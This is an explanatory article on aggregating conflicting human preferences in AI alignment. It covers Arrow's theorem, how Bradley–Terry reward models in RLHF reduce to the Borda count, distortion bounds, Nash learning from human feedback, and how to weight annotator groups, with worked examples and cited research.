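# Aggregating human preferences when groups disagree: compromise, intensity and minorities in value learning

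## What it means to combine preferences that conflict

Preference aggregation turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. Elections and committees that divide a budget both do this. Social choice theory is the study of the rules for doing it. It began in eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda argued for rival ways of counting votes. It took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about the limits of such rules.

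Developers of AI assistants now face the same problem. They train a chatbot partly on people's judgements about which of its answers are better, and those judgements conflict. For example, one person wants the plain truth about an illness, while another wants a gentler version. Developers who give everybody the same model have to combine these judgements into one way of behaving, whether or not they deliberately choose how.

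### Preference, utility and intensity

A preference is a comparison between two options. A person may prefer x to y, prefer y to x, or be indifferent between them. Theorists usually assume that each person can compare any two options and does so consistently, so that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Under these assumptions, each person can rank all the options from best to worst.

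A ranking is ordinal information, which gives only the order of the options. Cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps between them. It is usually expressed as a number for each option, called its utility, which measures how good the option is for a person by that person's own preferences. Suppose Ana's utilities for tea, coffee and water are 10, 9 and 0, while Ben's are 10, 1 and 0. They rank the drinks identically, but if the tea runs out, Ana hardly minds, while Ben loses nearly everything he cared about. Preference intensity here means the size of the gap between two options, or how much a person cares about getting one rather than the other.

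The last comparison needs an extra assumption, because utility numbers, like temperatures, have an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero. Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by five leaves her preferences unchanged. We can still say that her gap between coffee and water is nine times her gap between tea and coffee, because the unit cancels out. But to say that Ben's gap between tea and coffee is bigger than Ana's, we have to assume that a unit for him matches a unit for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats this assumption as separate from cardinal measurement.

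An aggregation rule is any procedure that takes everybody's preferences and returns one ranking, score or choice. Majority voting is one example. Another is dictatorship, which always copies the ranking of one fixed person. A third is the utilitarian rule, which chooses the option with the highest sum of utilities.

### Arrow's theorem, and the way out of it

Majority voting can produce circular group preferences even when each person's ranking is consistent, as Condorcet found in 1785. For example, suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In a majority vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

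Majority voting might just be a bad rule. Arrow asked whether any rule at all does better, and he set out what a decent one should do:

- It copes with any combination of rankings that people might bring.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's verdict on x against y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put some third option.
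- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based on rankings satisfies all five conditions. Some political scientists, following William Riker, have concluded that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) records others' reply that nobody should have insisted on all five. In practice, people usually drop the fourth. The Borda count, which scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the other options, violates that condition but satisfies the rest.

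Giving up a condition makes many rules possible, and they can produce different winners from the same ballots, so whoever chooses the rule can determine the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which breaks a circle by ignoring its narrowest majority, puts B first.

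The other solution is to give the rule more information than rankings. The rule can then add up everyone's utility for each option and rank the options by their totals. Because the totals are numbers, the resulting ranking cannot contain cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, x gets the larger total. The comparison of x with y does not depend on how anyone feels about z, and no single person decides every case. A sum therefore meets the conditions that no rule based only on rankings can meet together.

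Arrow knew about this and left utilities out on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's to another's. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 1 unit and another prefers B to A by 2 units. B has the higher total. But if each person's units are arbitrary, the first person's numbers could equally well be ten times larger, and then A has the higher total. A rule that adds these numbers is useless, because it can give opposite answers for the same people depending on the units chosen. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds if utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people. So using cardinal utilities avoids the impossibility only if there is also some way to compare how strongly different people feel.

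Comparing how well off different people are matters more for meeting Arrow's conditions than measuring how much better one option is than another. The maximin rule, which chooses the option that is best for whoever does worst under it, also meets all of the conditions, and it requires only knowing who is worse off than whom. Ratings such as "good" or "terrible" also require comparison between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they help only if the raters mean roughly the same thing by the words.

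### How human feedback becomes a single score

The best-known method for training a language model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

Developers first collect comparisons by showing an annotator a prompt and two possible answers and asking which is better. Next they train a separate model, called a reward model, to give every possible answer a single score, with higher scores for the answers annotators tend to pick. Finally they train the language model (the "policy") to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

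Getting from picks to scores requires an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the chance that an annotator prefers y to another answer y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Only the gap between the scores affects the probability. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The curve is S-shaped and flattens out towards certainty as the gap grows. Training works backwards from the annotators' picks to find the scores that make those picks most probable. If 60% of picks favour y over y′ and there are no other pairs to fit, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41.

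The formula was built to handle noise. Suppose everyone agrees that y is slightly better, but the difference is subtle and people get tired, so each annotator picks y with a probability of 60%. The fitted score gap of 0.41 then estimates a preference they all share, and more data will make the estimate more precise. If instead 60% of annotators would always pick y and 40% would always pick y′, the data and the fitted gap would be the same, but the gap would not describe any annotator's preference. More data would only measure the split between the groups more precisely. Whether y scores higher than y′, lower, or the same, the result contradicts at least one group.

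Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model means aggregating their preferences, not just estimating them. This applies some aggregation rule even if nobody chose one, and under idealised conditions that rule ranks answers as the Borda count does. Asking the same annotators the same question twice would help to tell noise from disagreement, but the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, split the task into extending known preferences to new answers and deciding how to combine preferences that differ. They found that RLHF researchers had worked almost entirely on the first.

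The last training step can make a modest lead much larger. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each answer in proportion to its old frequency times e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If two answers were equally common before this step and have the score gap of 0.41, the trained model gives them in a ratio of 3 to 2 when β is 1, which matches the annotators' split, and about 58 to 1 when β is 10.

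Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Picks will split about evenly if nobody cares which of two answers appears, but also if half the population loves the first and hates the second while the other half feels the reverse. One comparison from each person isn't enough to tell these populations apart.

Developers can replace the comparisons with a written list of principles and have a model judge answers against it, an approach known as constitutional AI. This doesn't solve the problem of conflicting preferences because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide who has a say in the list.

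### Three things that go by the name of averaging

People often propose to settle a disagreement by "averaging" the two sides. They may mean any of three procedures, which can lead to different decisions.

An assistant might serve two groups of equal size, one that wants single-line answers and another that wants a full page of explanation. A half-page answer would annoy both, because it is too long for the first group to read at a glance and too short for the second to learn from. This example assumes, for now, that utilities are comparable between the groups.

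| Length of answer | Utility for the one-line group | Utility for the full-page group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Half a page | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full page | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Splitting the difference, or taking the midpoint of the groups' positions, gives half a page. It ignores how much the groups value the lengths in between. Maximising average utility gives everyone one line every time. Mixing gives one line half the time and a full page half the time. If half a page were worth 7 to each group, maximising average utility would pick it too, so it can give the same result as splitting the difference even though only one of them takes utility into account.

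Mixing never has a higher average than the best single option, because a mixture's average lies between the averages of the options in it. Here the mixture's average is 4.75, so the case for mixing has to rest on something else, such as fairness. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may count against always giving the same reply to a controversial question, since any one reply will leave out considerations that matter to one side, and language models already vary their replies at random. A single reply that lists several views is a new option with its own utilities, rather than a mixture.

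Average utility also ignores how utility is distributed among people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have an average utility of 2. Anyone who thinks the even outcome is better needs a rule that depends on more than the average.

### Two examples to carry forward

FRANKNESS concerns how bluntly an assistant states a poor medical prognosis, on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0 it talks about care and support without mentioning the outlook, and at 10 it opens with the survival figures. Of its users, 60% (group A) want a setting of 2 and 40% (group B) want 8. The assistant cannot tell which group a user belongs to.

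Suppose everyone likes a setting less the further it lies from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting on them never produces a cycle when the number of voters is odd. Condorcet's paradox is therefore not the obstacle here. But the example doesn't specify how fast satisfaction falls with distance. A person who wants 8 might find 5 nearly as good, or nearly as bad as 2, and would rank the three settings in the same order either way. Even "splitting the difference" is ambiguous. It could mean choosing 5, the point halfway between the two favourites, or 4.4, the mean of everybody's favourites, which is lower because group A is larger.

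In a yes-or-no choice between X and Y, 60% of people mildly prefer X, and 40% prefer Y three times as strongly. X might be that an assistant writes jokes about a particular religion when a user asks, and Y that it declines. There is no option halfway between them. Arrow's theorem does not apply, since it needs at least three options, and majority voting gives a coherent answer, X. But votes don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. "Three times as strongly" is a comparison between people, meaning that the wrong outcome is three times as bad for each member of the 40% as for each member of the 60%. The example takes that figure as given, which nobody can do in real life.

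### The order of decisions

Anyone who combines preferences has to settle the following matters, roughly in this order, because the early choices limit the later ones.

1. What are the options? Conitzer and colleagues note that for a language model they could be whole models, single answers or probability distributions over answers. FRANKNESS with every setting from 0 to 10 is a different problem from FRANKNESS with only 2 and 8 on offer.
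2. Whose preferences count, and for how much? Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find this question at every stage of development, from whether to build a system at all, through the choice of data and labels, to the training objective. The right weights may differ from stage to stage, and they want a democratic body to set them.
3. What should people be asked? The question has to be natural to answer, informative about what people want, and usable in training. Plain comparisons are easy to give, but no later step can recover the intensity that they leave out.
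4. How do answers from different people go onto a common scale? Any rule that adds utilities depends on this, and so does the "three times" in YES OR NO.
5. Which aggregation rule applies, and with what limits on how badly anyone may fare?
6. Does the finished system behave as the rule intended? An election ends with a winner from a known list, whereas a reward model has to score answers that no annotator ever saw. Halpern and colleagues add that even a reward model with every desirable property can produce a policy without them, so the check has to look at what the trained assistant does.

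## What standard training does with disagreement

Standard RLHF settles most of these questions by default. Annotators compare answers from an earlier version of the model, and each annotator's influence is proportional to the number of comparisons they label. They say only which answer is better, and fitting the reward model then determines both the common scale and the aggregation rule.

The reward model also isn't given any information about who made which comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users, among other things, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income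 students. In the example, 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users get slightly better answers, while low-income students lose information that would have shown them how to afford college. Mentioning the grant therefore has higher average utility, but the reward model gives it a lower score.

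The same researchers found a version of this in real data. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, and the harmlessness model did so for 3.7%. The pooled model, whose training data didn't show which instruction a rater had followed, did so for 25.1%.

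### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A theorem identifies the rule that pooling applies. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z. The Borda score of y is its average share against an opponent z drawn at random from the answers that developers put up for comparison:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[P(y \succ z)\right]$$

A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it is trained on unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score.

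The proof is short. Fitting the scores r, as described earlier, means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\left[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins, and the right side is the share that the fitted model predicts. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it. So one answer has a higher r than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the second equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

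Suppose people ask an assistant about a contested policy. Answer P argues for the policy, answer C sets out both sides, and answer Q declines to discuss it. Of the annotators, 55% support the policy and rank the answers P, C, Q. The other 45% oppose it and rank them C, Q, P.

| Answer | Share against P | Share against C | Share against Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (argues for) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
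| C (both sides) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Q (declines) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

C comes first although a majority prefers P to it, because everyone ranks C above Q and 45% put P last. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner as the answer that no subgroup strongly objects to. They also repeat an old criticism that the rule can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

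Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option a was worth a to everyone if it was below 0.8. Otherwise, it was worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the rest. The option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than 0.7, but its Borda score is lower, at about 0.5 against 0.8, because half the population puts it at the bottom. The reward model's learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

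The Borda score also depends on which answers are in the pool. In the policy example, C comes first only if Q makes up more than 10% of the pool. Below that, P comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A language model can easily shift these proportions because it tends to produce the same answer in many wordings, and each rewording increases that answer's share of the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies. Someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

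The rule also doesn't always select a compromise. Suppose FRANKNESS can be set to 2, 5 or 8, and all users pick whichever setting is nearer to their favourite. Setting 2 wins 60% of its comparisons on average, setting 5 wins 50% and setting 8 wins 40%, so the majority's favourite wins. C won in the policy example because it had an opponent that everyone ranked below it, which setting 5 lacks.

Before fitting, many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the rest as noise. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the policy example, P wins two of these votes, C wins one and Q wins none, so P, the majority's favourite, replaces the compromise, C, in first place. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability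 Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a related finding by Xiao and others that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

### A model that answers like a randomly drawn annotator

The Borda theorem identifies the highest-scoring answer, but not how often the trained model gives it or how well each person fares as a result. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out both for queries with two possible answers.

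They describe each answer by a list of features, such as its length or its political slant. For a query z, let α_z be the difference between the features of the first answer and those of the second. Person n has a fixed weight for each feature, collected in a list θ_n, so this person's utility gap between the two answers is the weighted sum α_z·θ_n. Let μ_z be the share of labels that favour the first answer. Training fits a single list of weights θ̂ to everyone's labels, and the model then gives the first answer with probability σ(α_z·θ̂). Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

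$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\alpha_z\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\mu_z-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\alpha_z\right]$$

Multiplying the left side by θ_n gives person n's average gain from the model, compared with choosing each answer by a coin toss. Multiplying the right side by θ_n gives the same person's average gain from following the pick of an annotator drawn at random for each query. The two gains are equal for every person when averaged over all queries, though the model may still differ from the random annotator on any single query.

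The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same fixed features. If training also changes the features, as it often does, the result is only approximate.
- Users send the same mix of queries that the annotators labelled.
- The model samples its answers at the fitted probabilities, instead of always giving the answer with the higher score.

If annotators also answer without noise, and each labels the same share of every kind of query, the trained model is equivalent to random dictatorship, in which the preference of one randomly chosen person decides the outcome. Total utility under this rule can fall arbitrarily far below the best available. With noisy answers, the gap between the model and random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as annotators become more consistent.

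Having a random annotator label each query gives a minority some influence, which a majority vote on every query would not. But it doesn't protect any particular person. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences for 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers, and calculated that some would fare worse under a pooled reward model than with coin tosses. The same was true of the model that maximised total utility, so RLHF isn't the only method that can harm some individuals.

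RLHF doesn't maximise total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied how total utility changes when one annotator's labels on one query get slightly more weight. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero, but individual changes can still raise or lower total utility. Wherever one would raise it, a different weighting of the same labels would have produced a better model.

### How strength of feeling enters, and where it stops counting

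A single comparison doesn't record the intensity of a preference, but a large pool of noisy comparisons partly reflects it. People with a weak preference between two answers choose almost at random, while people with a strong preference choose the same answer nearly every time. Each person with a strong preference therefore has more effect on the share of choices each answer receives.

In YES OR NO, 60% of people mildly prefer X and 40% prefer Y three times as strongly. Suppose each person answers according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own. With a utility gap of 1 for the first group and 3 for the second, the pooled share for X is

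$$0.6\,\sigma(1) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.439 + 0.019 \approx 0.46$$

The minority wins. The outcome changes when both gaps grow in proportion:

| Gap for the 60% | Gap for the 40% | Chance that one of the 60% picks X | Chance that one of the 40% picks X | Pooled share for X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 48.5% | Y |
| 1 | 3 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 45.8% | Y |
| 2 | 6 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 52.9% | X |
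| No noise | No noise | 100% | 0% | 60.0% | X |

Wherever the table gives gaps, the intense group's gap is three times the mild group's. Y always has the higher total utility, because 40 people with a gap of 3 outweigh 60 people with a gap of 1. X overtakes Y when the mild group's gap reaches about 1.6. By then the intense group already picks Y about 99% of the time, so stronger feeling can hardly change its answers. The mild group can still become more consistent, and as it does, it picks X more often.

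These gaps are measured relative to the noise in people's answers, so doubling both gaps has the same effect as halving the noise. A developer who got more careful answers by giving annotators more time could therefore turn the result against the minority, even though nobody had changed their mind. It's hard to defend a rule that gives intense preferences more influence when annotators are careless.

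Siththaranjan and colleagues found similar flattening even when annotators make no errors, provided there are many options. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with a percentile, the share of all options they like less. If someone's utilities have a bell-shaped distribution, percentiles differ little among the options they like most or least, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in a sum of utilities. This hurts the low-income students in the researchers' college example, but they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

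### What comparison shares cannot reveal

No method can, in general, work backwards from the shares to total utility, because populations with opposite interests can produce identical data. The third row of the table shows a pooled share of 53% for X in a population for whom Y has the higher total utility. If everyone in a second population had the same faint preference for X, with a utility gap of about 0.12, the share for X would also be 53%, but X would have the higher total. With one comparison from each person, a developer would see the same split in both cases and would have to choose the same answer.

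The problem comes from the curve that relates utility gaps to choice probabilities. If it were a straight line, averaging everyone's choice probabilities would reveal the average utility gap, and a large enough sample would identify the better option. Halpern and colleagues note that with any other shape, the problem arises even with two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version for annotators who answer without noise. For every deterministic method that learns from anonymous comparisons, there is some population whose options it fails to rank by average utility, however much data it has. Developers can recover some of the missing information by collecting richer feedback, such as several linked answers from the same person.

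Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons do rank answers by average utility if individuals' departures from that average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each one, as long as the distribution isn't too unusual. These conditions might be roughly true of small differences in taste about wording, but they are false of the Pell Grant, where disagreement is concentrated on one kind of content and one group has far more at stake.

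### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility can be lost because these intensities are missing. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1. An annotator whose utilities for two answers differ by d picks the preferred one with probability σ(ηd), where η measures how closely annotators' choices follow their utilities.

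No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

given enough possible answers. This is close to η/2 once η is larger than about 5. The proof builds a population that hides its best option. For example, let η be 10, and suppose 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few who care always vote for the special answer, the many who hardly care vote against it only slightly more often than not, and every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

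If people give more than one comparison each, a complex enough method might find the special answer from patterns in each person's choices. But the bound still applies to any rule that gives little or no weight to an answer that loses every head-to-head majority vote. Such rules include the Borda count and most other reasonable voting rules.

Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. For large η, its distortion is at least about η. It never exceeds the square of the expression above, and that square is of order η². These bounds assume that training does not constrain the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour.

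| Precision η | How often someone with the largest possible gap picks their favourite | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

In older work on distortion, where voters answer without noise, the Borda count has infinite distortion. Noise helps here because it reveals some information about intensity, so the guarantees weaken as annotators become more precise. This matches what happened to the minority in YES OR NO.

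In practice, RLHF penalises drift from the earlier model, which makes the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a situation in which nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that the earlier model almost never gives. The fitted scores are accurate for comparisons with c but can put two other answers, a and b, in the wrong order. Because the penalty makes c practically unavailable, the model has to choose between a and b using those scores. The resulting loss can grow exponentially with η. The example requires a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can get when the two match. These figures all describe the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much utility RLHF loses with real users.

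### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and others proposed, does reach the limit of about η/2, with or without the penalty for drift. It trains a model of how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than a model that gives each answer a single score. It then treats the choice of policy as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Training searches for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every possible opponent. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the policy always gives that answer. If majorities run in a circle, as in Condorcet's example with A, B and C, the policy chooses among the three at random. Social choice theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. The guarantee holds because one possible opponent is the policy with the highest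 average utility, and no policy can win half its comparisons against that opponent without achieving a reasonable share of the opponent's utility.

This guarantee concerns the worst case and does little for an intense minority. With only two options, Nash learning without a drift penalty picks the one with more than half of the pooled share, so in YES OR NO it picks X whenever standard training scores X higher. In the policy example it always picks P, the divisive answer, because P beats each of the others 55 to 45. Someone who wants broadly tolerated answers might reasonably prefer the Borda count despite its weaker guarantee.

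### When scores have to generalise

The Borda theorem assumed that each answer could have any score. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features, and changing one score changes others. As a result, the model can violate even Arrow's condition that y ranks above z if everyone prefers y to z. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) summarises joint work with Ge and others, who proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model can violate this condition when its scores are weighted sums of fixed features. The result also covers a broad family of similar training objectives.

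The failure arises because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. Suppose most comparisons depend on length and tone, and a few depend on a small detail that everyone agrees about. The weights that best fit most of the data may then reverse a pair whose order everyone agrees on. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Micha and coauthors also found a rule that avoids the problem, a version of Copeland's rule that considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences.

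Richer features help a reward model only up to a point. Dong and colleagues consider three answers where two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To match these shares, each answer would need to score about 0.69 more than the next, and the third would need to score 0.69 more than the first, which is impossible. A reward model with crude features may not distinguish the first answer from the third, in which case it misses a real preference. Finer features let it distinguish all three, but no set of scores can match the preferences among them. In tests on artificial data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

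### Narrowing under strong optimisation

The random-annotator theorem assumes that the model samples at the fitted probabilities. Training often favours the higher-scoring answer more strongly than that, and β sets how strongly in the idealised formula from earlier. In YES OR NO with gaps of 2 and 6, 53% of picks favour X and the score gap is about 0.12. If X and Y were equally common before training, the model gives X 53% of the time when β is 1, about 77% when β is 10, and 99.7% when β is 50.

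Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse, and cite studies in which strong optimisation amplified majority views and made a model's answers less varied. In this example it also turns a small error into a nearly total one, because Y has the higher total utility. Some researchers keep the single reward model and limit how hard training pushes towards high scores. This preserves some answers for the minority, but the same β controls how strongly training suppresses answers that everyone dislikes, so with a weaker push the model also gives more of those.

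## Choosing the groups and their weights

Developers who combine preferences first have to decide whether to count individuals, demographic groups such as men and women, or clusters of people who give similar answers. They also have to give each unit a weight, which can match its share of the annotator pool or of the population, or be the same for every group.

These choices can change the result greatly. In FRANKNESS, group A wants a setting of 2 and group B wants 8. Suppose A supplies 80% of the annotators and the developer sets the assistant to the weighted average of people's favourite settings.

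| Basis for the weights | Weight of group A | Weight of group B | Average setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator pool | 80% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Population | 60% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Equality between groups | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |

A majority vote is less sensitive. It picks 2 with pool weights and with population weights, and it ties when the groups count equally.

### Where the boundaries between groups lie

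The figure of 5.0 depends on treating A and B as the groups, and dividing the same people differently can change the result even if nobody's preferences change. If the developer divides them by sex, and each sex has the same 60/40 mix of A and B, the average is 4.4 for both women and men, so the midpoint is also 4.4. If the developer instead splits A into older and younger members and counts the three groups equally, the result is 4.0, because A's favourite now enters the average twice.

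Boundaries matter even more if each group first picks a setting by majority and the groups then vote. If the groups are the two sexes, both pick 2. But the developer could instead form three groups of equal size, two of them 60% B and one with no B members. B is still 40% of the population, but 8 now wins by two groups to one, just as a party can win through gerrymandered electoral districts.

Counting individuals avoids this problem, because their average doesn't depend on how anyone sorts them into groups. If A and B count equally instead, each member of B has one and a half times the influence of each member of A. Some federations accept a similar inequality when they give small states extra seats, but they can justify treating states as the units. If the developer weights the groups equally because B would otherwise fare badly, a rule that protects the worst-off group addresses that more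 directly.

The groups could be opinion clusters, as A and B are, but clusters depend on which questions people answered and how many clusters the developer's software looks for. Weighting clusters equally would also give a fringe a lot of power. Suppose 1% of users, until now part of B, want a setting of 10 and form their own cluster. The average over individuals rises only from 4.40 to 4.42, while the average over the three clusters jumps to 6.7. People who knew about the rule could gain influence by coordinating their answers.

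### From the annotator pool to the population

*Whose Preferences?*, a lecture from Stanford University's course on learning from human preferences, shows how counting labels rather than people can amplify an initial advantage. In its hypothetical example, an assistant helps 5,000 conference reviewers write reviews. A senior professor who teaches little supplies long, prompt reviews, and a postdoc who reviews at midnight supplies short ones. The assistant learns the professor's style, so the postdoc finds it unhelpful and uses the assistant less, and the next round of data contains even less from people like the postdoc. In the lecture's simple model of this loop, a 10% initial advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. These figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real system.

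Dividing each annotator's contribution by the number of labels they gave removes the effect of volume but doesn't correct for who joined the pool. To correct for this, the developer can weight each annotator by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In FRANKNESS, each annotator from A gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each from B gets 0.4/0.2 = 2, which restores the average of 4.4.

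The correction makes the result noisier, because it now leans on fewer people. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here w_i is annotator i's weight. With 80 annotators from A and 20 from B, population weights give an effective sample of 80 people, and weighting the two groups equally gives 64. Weighting cannot represent a group that has no annotators.

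Somebody also has to choose which population the weights should match. For FRANKNESS it could be all adults, all users of the assistant, or only people who ask about a serious illness, and B's share may differ across these populations. Users aren't always the right choice. In the college example, weights that matched the mostly high-income users would have reproduced the problem with the Pell Grant. In YES OR NO, members of the religion have a stake in the jokes whether or not they use the assistant.

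### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Population weights usually rely on demographic categories because a census records those but not opinions about chatbots. The weights bring the trained model closer to the population's preferences only to the extent that demographics, or something correlated with them, predict those preferences.

In most rating tasks, raters' recorded characteristics predict their ratings only weakly. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from the texts and how much from the raters' characteristics, which always included demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation,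 and between a quarter and 70% remained unexplained by either. By contrast, similar characteristics explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. The calculation left out combinations of characteristics, so it may understate their influence somewhat.

Disagreement about AI safety fits this pattern. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a version of DICES, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, in which 123 people rated each conversation for safety. Agreement among raters was only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, yet demographics predicted the ratings poorly. The same comparison found stronger demographic effects elsewhere, such as that of age on toxicity ratings.

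Groups can differ on average even when membership is a poor guide to any one member's views. Inferring an individual's views from the group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how far this fallacy affects models of annotators. Using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, they trained a model to predict each person's labels on new comments. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same relative sizes. Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with using random groups or no groups.

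That model had already seen labels from each person, so group membership might have had little to add. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, therefore also tested a model on people it had never seen. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans across five tasks, including a version of DICES. For unseen people, knowing age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions. For people in the training data, these attributes helped, but knowing who gave the rating helped far more. The gains from attributes came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, so the model was using the combination to identify individuals.

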